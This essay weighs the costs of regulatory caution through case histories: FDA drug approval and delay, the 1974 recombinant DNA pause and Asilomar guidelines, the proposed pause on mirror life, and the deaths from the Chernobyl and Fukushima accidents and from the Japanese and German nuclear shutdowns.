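A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or does more harm than good, which statisticians call a Type I error. It can also reject a drug that works, a Type II error. Delaying a good drug is a temporary Type II error, since patients go without it until it is approved.

Parents, journalists and members of Congress could see the children whom thalidomide had injured, but deaths caused by delays in approving drugs are hard to identify. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a drug that prevents second heart attacks, and officials expected it to save up to 10,000 lives a year. If they were right, as many as 800 people had died for each month of delay. Officials can expect a congressional hearing if they approve a bad drug, but when they delay a good one, usually only its maker complains, and people discount the maker as an interested party.

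Regulators therefore have a reason to be stricter than patients would want, but they may not be, because companies also press them to approve drugs. To find out, researchers have to estimate how many useful drugs strict rules delay or prevent.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman, the economist who doubted that car safety rules saved lives, made the best-known attempt in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

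To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a model in which companies develop more drugs when sales of prescriptions and doctors' services grow. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the period that followed. That was roughly 25 a year more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

Patients could still have gained if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have found the new drugs disappointing and stopped prescribing them. But the new drugs of 1960–62 had the same average market share four years after launch as in their first year, about 8 per cent. He concluded that the law cost patients $300–400 million a year in the value of the drugs it kept off the market, and another $50 million because fewer new drugs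 meant less price competition. On the assumptions most favourable to the law, it saved them $100–150 million in spending on ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all the drugs they bought.

One weakness is that he blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Companies may also have run out of easy discoveries, or become more cautious after thalidomide regardless of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science and had been through the same scare, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If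 the American decline would otherwise have matched the British one, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Their more careful estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise.

This design tends to understate the effect, because Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. It is better evidence than Peltzman's projection, and it supports a milder version of his claim.

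Peltzman's argument that few drugs were useless assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Seidman doubts that doctors learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, since many patients recover anyway. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs already on the market, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or 31 per cent. Many of them were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman left out of his main calculation, so this doesn't directly contradict his figures. But these products had stayed on the market even though doctors had been prescribing them for years.

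The 1973 article also did not address drug safety. In a longer study, Peltzman weighed an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major advances and again found the law harmful. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented. The evidence that the law greatly reduced innovation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it harmed patients overall.

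Critics called the later arrival of medicines in the United States the "drug lag". In 1960–61 Americans received slightly more new drugs than the British, but from 1966 to 1971 they received about half as many. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages of paperwork for a drug it marketed in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

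Earlier access also caused harm. British doctors could prescribe the heart drug practolol from 1970, but it damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Americans, who did not get the drug, avoided these injuries but also went without its benefits.

### Faster reviews

Some of the delay protected nobody, because finished applications sat in a queue. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application, hire more reviewers with the money and commit itself to deadlines. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It also found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 per cent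 of those approved in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could easily be chance.

In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the quicker approvals had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The same year, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to run into serious safety problems later as drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The two findings are compatible, since faster reviews could save lives overall even if rushed decisions at the deadline led to some deaths.

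The fees shortened the wait for a decision without reducing the evidence a company had to provide. Accepting weaker evidence is a harder choice, because some of the additional approvals will be mistakes.

### A different error rate for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated how many such mistakes a regulator should accept. Researchers usually design a trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. Isakov and her co-authors calculated the chance that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, so by this measure the usual standard is far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is somewhat too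 lenient.

The earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the calculation. It measures harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo use national figures on death and disability to score pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07. Missing a drug that works is therefore about ten times as harmful to a patient as taking a useless one. They assume that the drug has an even chance of working and that its effect, if any, is modest.

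At the end of a trial, researchers divide the gap between the two groups by the size of gap that chance typically produces. With 1,027 patients in each group, a useless drug scores 0 on average and a working drug about 2.8. If approving a useless drug and rejecting a working one were equally bad, the regulator should put the pass mark halfway between those scores, at 1.4. Because rejecting a working drug is ten times as bad in this case, the formula lowers the mark by about 0.8 (the natural logarithm of ten, divided by 2.8). The pass mark is then about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96.

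Suppose 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer go through trials of this size, and half of them work. Counting 0.07 for each useless drug approved and 0.71 for each working drug rejected gives these results:

| | Conventional pass mark (1.96) | Harm-minimising pass mark (about 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved, out of 100 | 2 or 3 | 28 |
| Working drugs rejected, out of 100 | 19 | 1 |
| Total harm score | about 14 | about 3 |

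The lower standard of proof lets through ten times as many useless drugs but still does much less harm, because patients with pancreatic cancer have so little to lose.

The calculation leaves out several costs of a useless drug. Patients or insurers pay for it, some patients may take it in place of something better, and once it is on sale, researchers find it harder to recruit people for a trial that might show it doesn't work. The answer also depends heavily on the initial guess of how likely the drug is to work. If that guess is 60 per cent, the best error rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug would pass about half the time. A regulator would have to defend the guess in public against companies with strong reasons to be optimistic. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian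 arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's treatment of the starting estimate as information from before the study instead of a subjective belief.

### Access that patients won

People with AIDS made the same argument in the 1980s. In September 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. The FDA approved AZT six months later, but it was the only treatment, and patients who were likely to die within two years had to wait years for other drugs to be tested. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 people.

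The FDA had already begun to widen what it now calls expanded access, which lets seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The agency grants nearly all requests, though the company must also agree to supply the drug. From 1989, people with AIDS could get the drug ddI this way while its trials continued.

In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. It lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate, a measurement that probably predicts whether patients will live longer or feel better, but the company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. For AIDS drugs, the surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

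A surrogate measure such as CD4 count can mislead. The Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France gave AZT to infected people who had no symptoms yet, either at once or only when they fell ill. Those who started at once had higher CD4 counts for years, but after three years 92 per cent of them were alive, compared with 94 per cent of the others. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, some of the activists who had fought for faster approval, asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the next important AIDS drug, without a larger trial. The group had found that quick approval left doctors with drugs they did not know how to use.

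The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 anyway, and approved a related drug, indinavir, in 1996 after reviewing it for only 42 days. Doctors combined these drugs with older ones, and American deaths from AIDS fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 1997. If the approvals had come a year later, thousands more people would have died.

The record since then is more mixed, and most accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA had granted between 2013 and 2017, each for a particular use of a cancer drug. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of these uses. The FDA had still converted 29 of the approvals to regular approval, in some cases because the drug delayed tumour growth. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven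 were unresolved.

So fewer than half had a proven benefit on the measures that matter most to patients. That could be an acceptable rate for people with no other treatment, as the pancreatic cancer calculation suggests, if someone promptly finds out which drugs failed. Companies had little reason to hurry, since they could sell the drugs in the meantime. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug that fails.

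### Vioxx and monitoring after sale

Besides missing rare side effects, trials tend to be short, and researchers often exclude people who are old, pregnant or suffering from several illnesses.

In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller meant for people with arthritis whose stomachs could not tolerate older drugs. Merck had tested it on about 5,000 patients, mostly for less than a year. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients showed that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than the older painkiller naproxen, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected its users' hearts. The FDA added information about the heart attacks to the label in 2002, and doctors kept prescribing the drug.

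Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, when a three-year trial against a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues compared heart attacks among users of different painkillers in the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

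Those figures amount to roughly one case for every 140 to 230 users. A doctor with a hundred patients on Vioxx would expect less than one additional heart attack, among several that elderly people would have had anyway. Alert doctors could recognise the rare injury that thalidomide caused, but heart attacks were the most common cause of death in the country. Millions of people used Vioxx over five years, yet ordinary practice revealed almost nothing about the harm until researchers compared users with non-users, in trials or in large sets of records. The Swiss epidemiologist Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials and found that the evidence of more heart attacks was clear by the end of 2000, nearly four years before the withdrawal.

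In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build by 2012 a system that could search the health records of 100 million patients. The agency had relied heavily on doctors to report suspected side effects, and a doctor who sees an ordinary heart attack has no particular reason to report it.

The FDA can now also approve a dangerous drug on condition that only certain people use it. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors, pharmacists and patients must register, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. In Brazil, where doctors had prescribed thalidomide for leprosy since the 1960s under looser controls, children continued to be born with the same injuries.

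## Recombinant DNA: a research pause that was later relaxed

Congress tightened the drug laws after thalidomide had injured thousands of children. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been hurt. They acted on a suspicion of harm, as the Rio wording allows governments to do, but no government had ordered them to.

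### Gene splicing and the feared harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between unrelated species using restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one, EcoRI, that leaves short "sticky" strands at the cut ends. Any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI have matching ends, so scientists can join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. A bacterium that receives the plasmid passes the toad gene to its descendants. Biologists call the joined molecule recombinant DNA.

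Most of them used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, usually a strain called K-12 taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz told a summer course that she planned to copy SV40 genes inside *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could settle in people's intestines and spread. Berg postponed the experiment.

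Millions of people had already been exposed to SV40 through early polio vaccine, because manufacturers had grown the vaccine in monkey cells and the virus had contaminated some batches. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that scientists reviewed the evidence in January 1973 and found no sign of more cancer among the recipients. But by that summer Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

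### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other self-copying DNA. The eleven signatories, who included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

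Other gene splicing could continue. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg objects to the idea that the group called for a general halt. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. Their difficulty, as Fredrickson describes it, was that the experiments they had postponed were the ones most likely to show whether the fear was justified.

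Sydney Brenner, a biologist working in Britain, promoted a way around this that became known as biological containment. Scientists could weaken the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, which would make an escape much less dangerous whatever genes they carried.

Lawyers then spent an evening describing negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. This made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final statement.

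Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the agreement in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The agreement sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matched each to a level of containment, which would start strict and change as knowledge improved. It still deferred experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

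### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the agreement as interim rules the day after the conference. It issued full guidelines in June 1976, with separate scales for the laboratory and the organism:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice with microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
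| P3 | Whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known microbes |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

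Each type of experiment had to meet a minimum on both scales, but a stronger barrier on one could make up for a weaker one on the other. For example, researchers cloning random fragments of monkey or human DNA could use either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

At first, the guidelines applied only to scientists funded by the NIH. Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that other federal agencies then imposed them on the researchers they funded and that most companies chose to comply.

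### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. In June 1977 such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 could not realistically become an epidemic germ. A bacterium needs many traits working together to colonise a gut and cause disease. K-12 lacked several of these after fifty years in laboratories, and one fragment of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply all the missing ones.

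Much of this was not new. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but participants had little time to absorb it. Then in 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make a working protein in *E. coli*. By October of that year, one signatory of the 1974 letter had concluded that the evidence did not support the original fear.

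The NIH needed another year to act on this evidence, because it had written no procedure for changing the guidelines. It proposed a revision in September 1977, held hearings and received 170 letters. The new guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment requirements for others and set out a procedure for further changes.

The next relaxation was based partly on a direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Opponents sued to stop the study, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. Mice that swallowed the bacteria stayed healthy. Some injected preparations of the spliced DNA caused infection, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics took these infections as evidence of danger, and noted that some weakened strains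 had survived in people at higher levels than predicted.

The NIH's advisory committee judged the risk small anyway. In January 1980 the agency lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies. In November it did the same for experiments with other host cells.

Later steps to relax the rules were based more on experience than on new tests. Thousands of experiments had produced no known illness. In July 1981, after representatives of the local safety committees wrote in support, the NIH exempted K-12 work. A proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary failed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to simplify them but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

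Scientists resumed the work after seven months, but the first substantial easing of the restrictions came four and a half years after the 1974 letter. The later delay probably did more harm than the pause. The rules barely changed for thirty months while the science advanced, and researchers had to wait for space in the few high-containment laboratories. Harm to patients is harder to identify. The first medicine made by gene splicing, human insulin, reached the American market in 1982, but people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

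The benefits are also uncertain, since no one has identified a harm that the pause prevented. Berg has suggested that early caution reassured the public and helped the field succeed. But it also spread alarm. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in the 1977–78 session, though none became law, and an environmental group sued to stop the research entirely.

### Why scientists complied

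In 1974 few laboratories could splice genes, and the people who had developed the technique signed the letter calling for the pause. Scientists earn their reputations by publishing first, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get credit. The pause covered two types of experiment, and the letter promised a conference early the following year, which made waiting easier to accept.

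Public funding mattered most after rules replaced the pause, because the NIH paid for the great majority of this research and could withdraw a grant without any new law.

Commercial pressure was weak at first but grew quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A university team in San Francisco then broke the NIH rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Companies also had a reason to avoid NIH review, because the agency could not fully protect their trade secrets.

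Fredrickson recalls that the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after Asilomar. Formal guidelines backed by grants replaced them just in time. AI companies that consider slowing down voluntarily face strong commercial pressure from the start.

### What the scientists left out

Berg chose the Asilomar participants, and nearly all were leading molecular biologists. On the third day they received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that the profession could not regulate itself wisely and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

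Historians have since criticised the meeting as technocratic because the participants treated gene splicing as a laboratory safety problem and set aside its ethical and social effects. Some scientists had worried since 1969 about eugenics and who would control the technology. One participant later regretted that the conference had done little about big business's influence on universities, which soon became a prominent issue.

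A narrow agenda helped 150 people agree in under four days. But the limited guest list weakened their technical judgement, since more specialists in infectious disease might have made the first rules less strict. Public involvement did not necessarily lead to a ban. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that Harvard and MIT had agreed to pause P3 work while eight citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the question. The city then allowed the research under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

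The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the international treaty against such weapons took effect a month after Asilomar. In 1982 the NIH committee relied on that treaty when it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons.

The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, although Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar and one had spoken there of an undivided scientific community. Defectors later described a secret programme, Biopreparat, that used genetic engineering to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was work that scientists had been asked to postpone in the 1974 letter. A pause that depends on openness and shared grants cannot restrain a government working in secret.

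### Mirror life

Biologists are now discussing a pause on mirror life, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists already make individual molecules of the opposite form. The body breaks these down slowly, which is useful in a medicine. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules.

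The World Health Organization describes the danger in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations. A mirror bacterium might evade them all, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. Most antibiotics would not work against it. Doctors might develop new treatments for people, but probably nobody could protect every vulnerable species.

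In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". Several of them had once hoped to make such organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their proposal has no end date and, like the Wingspread statement, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. They also rejected an exception for organisms with built-in biological containment, the safeguard that allowed recombinant DNA work to resume in 1975. A containment failure could be impossible to correct if the escaped organism had no natural enemies.

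The fears of 1974 proved exaggerated, and fears about mirror life might too. A mirror bacterium would find less usable food, and its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records similar disagreement at a September 2025 workshop, where one speaker said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Participants suggested exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror components. That could show how an immune system responds, but not how a living mirror organism would behave in soil or the sea. In the 1970s researchers could settle much of the argument by testing the actual bacteria, which were nearly harmless, but a decisive test of mirror life would require making the organism people fear.

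The case for waiting is also stronger for mirror bacteria because delay would sacrifice little. Gene splicing promised new medicines and a better understanding of disease, while the main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules. According to the WHO, chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without the bacteria.

The harder decision is where to stop before reaching a mirror cell. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell machinery that builds proteins, because it might lead to a cell that can copy itself. Others at the workshop thought large technical obstacles would remain. A mirror ribosome could also produce useful drugs.

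Scientists have discussed these questions more widely than their predecessors did. In February 2025, researchers returned to Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary and, with participants from ethics, law and security, discussed mirror life, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported plans for further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for a global forum to agree on red lines.

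As in 1974, few laboratories could attempt the work, and public funders could refuse to pay for it. But this pause would have to last indefinitely. The WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, while *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts expect it could happen within a few decades. The UN board expects progress to make the work cheaper and to let more people try. The Straits Times article therefore calls for binding international rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which would also catch people who had never agreed to a pause.

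## Nuclear power: the cost of accidents and the cost of closing plants

Researchers can estimate the harm from both nuclear accidents and plant closures, but nobody can say what the recombinant DNA pause prevented or how many patients it harmed. Two large nuclear accidents spread radioactive material over inhabited land, and after the second, Japan and Germany shut down reactors that had not failed. Those shutdowns are a test of Sunstein's warning that giving up nuclear power carries its own risks.

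### Deaths from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 operators lost control of one of the four reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and it exploded. The reactor had no containment structure, the steel and concrete shell that surrounds most reactors, so radioactive material escaped into the air. Two workers died almost at once. Another 134 people developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died in the following weeks.

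Soviet officials did not admit the Chernobyl accident for at least three days, until after sensors at a Swedish plant had picked up the fallout. Meanwhile, children drank milk containing iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a prompt warning about milk would have prevented much of the damage. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has linked about 4,800 thyroid cancers to the accident. Most patients survive this cancer. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* applies normal survival rates to estimate that these cancers caused between 96 and 385 deaths, and estimates 300 to 500 deaths from the accident overall.

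Other estimates are far higher because they add cancers that nobody can trace to the accident. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), compares three projections. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv). An average European receives about 20 mSv from natural sources in 20 years.

| People counted | Number | Average dose | Predicted cancer deaths |
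|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 |
| The same people and others in contaminated areas | 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 |
| Nearly all of Europe | 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |

The first figure is the best known because a UN press release presented it as a new finding in 2005. Scientific American traced it to a 1996 paper by seven scientists. The World Health Organization's 2006 report gave a figure of up to 9,000 deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*.

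### Why estimates for low doses differ

The three projections are compatible because each covers more people than the last. The dispute is about whether a dose as small as 0.5 mSv does any harm. Scientists know the risk of high doses mainly from studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the linear no-threshold model, risk falls in proportion to dose from those levels down to zero, so no dose is completely safe.

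Under this model, very small risks add up across a large population. The 570 million Europeans received a combined dose of about 285,000 sieverts, so the estimated 16,000 deaths amount to between five and six per 100 sieverts. The average extra risk per person is about one in 36,000. IARC expects several hundred million cancers in Europe by 2065 from other causes, so the increase would probably never show up in national statistics.

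If very low doses are harmless, most of the 16,000 deaths will never happen. Our World in Data leans toward this view, partly because cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher close to the plant. But this is weak evidence against a small risk, which would not show up in such figures. The risk per unit of dose could also be higher at low doses than IARC's model assumes. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl* quotes the American expert committee behind that model, which accepted that errors were possible in both directions, and reports projections from 9,000 to 93,000 deaths. The evidence does not rule out either a few hundred deaths or tens of thousands.

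### Fukushima and its evacuation

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The radiation killed nobody at the time, but the Japanese government has since attributed one worker's lung cancer death to it.

The UN committee concluded that future health effects were "unlikely to be discernible", according to the UN Information Service (2021). Any increase would be too small to detect, though not necessarily zero. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University applied the no-threshold model in 2012 and estimated about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Doctors have found more thyroid cancer than usual among local children, but the committee's view is that mass screening may have picked up tumours that would never have caused symptoms, according to a summary by Japan's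 Ministry of the Environment.

The evacuation around Fukushima killed far more people than radiation did. Over 160,000 people left the area, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. By September 2020 the government had attributed 2,313 deaths to causes such as stress, removal from care homes and interrupted treatment. Some of these people might have died because of the earthquake and tsunami anyway. Nobody knows how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed, and officials ordered the evacuation while the reactors were still out of control. That uncertainty was a good reason to evacuate quickly, but a much weaker reason to keep people away for years.

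### Japan's shutdown and deaths from cold

Japanese reactors closed one by one for routine inspections after the accident, and the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. Some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so their prices rose by different amounts. The study first estimated how much households cut their electricity use as prices rose. It then tested whether cold weather became deadlier where prices had risen more, since people who heat their homes less are more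 vulnerable to cold.

They compared these 1,280 deaths with an official count of 1,232 evacuation deaths and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The official count has since nearly doubled, which weakens the comparison, and the abstract of the version published in 2021 leaves the comparison out. But the 1,280 deaths come from about a quarter of the population. If the rest of Japan had responded the same way, the total would be around 4,600.

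People also used less electricity because the government ran energy-saving campaigns. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. This makes it harder to say how many deaths higher prices caused, though the government ran the campaigns because of shortages caused by the shutdown. Some of the deaths came from the way Japan handled the closure, since a government could have kept the reactors closed and subsidised heating for old people. The study also leaves out a benefit of the closure, which was the chance to check reactors in an earthquake zone before restarting them, and a harm, which was the deaths from burning more fossil fuel.

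### Germany's phase-out and deaths from air pollution

Germany had 17 reactors in 2011, and Angela Merkel's government had recently extended their lives into the 2030s. Within months of Fukushima, it permanently closed eight of them and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the effect of the closures with a machine learning model trained on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output. The model predicted how much each plant would have produced from 2011 to 2017 with and without the closures. By this estimate, the closures lowered nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about a tenth of Germany's electricity consumption. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite, a dirtier kind of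 coal, replaced most of the rest.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At $7.9 million per life, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of $12.2 billion a year. Climate damage and higher operating costs make up most of the rest. They estimated the benefit of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), reduced the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

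Defenders of the phase-out point out that wind and solar power grew by more than enough to fill the gap, but economists reply in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. The closures may also have led Germany to build renewables faster. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this, the 2020 estimate fell only to $10.4 billion, and *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that the published study's main result also holds with this kind of adjustment.

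The death toll is less certain. The 1,100 figure uses estimates of harm per plant from Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns against coal power. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave about half the cost, but it counted only people living within 20 kilometres. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 5,800 avoidable deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives 24,000, but WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power and assumes that coal replaced nearly all the lost output.

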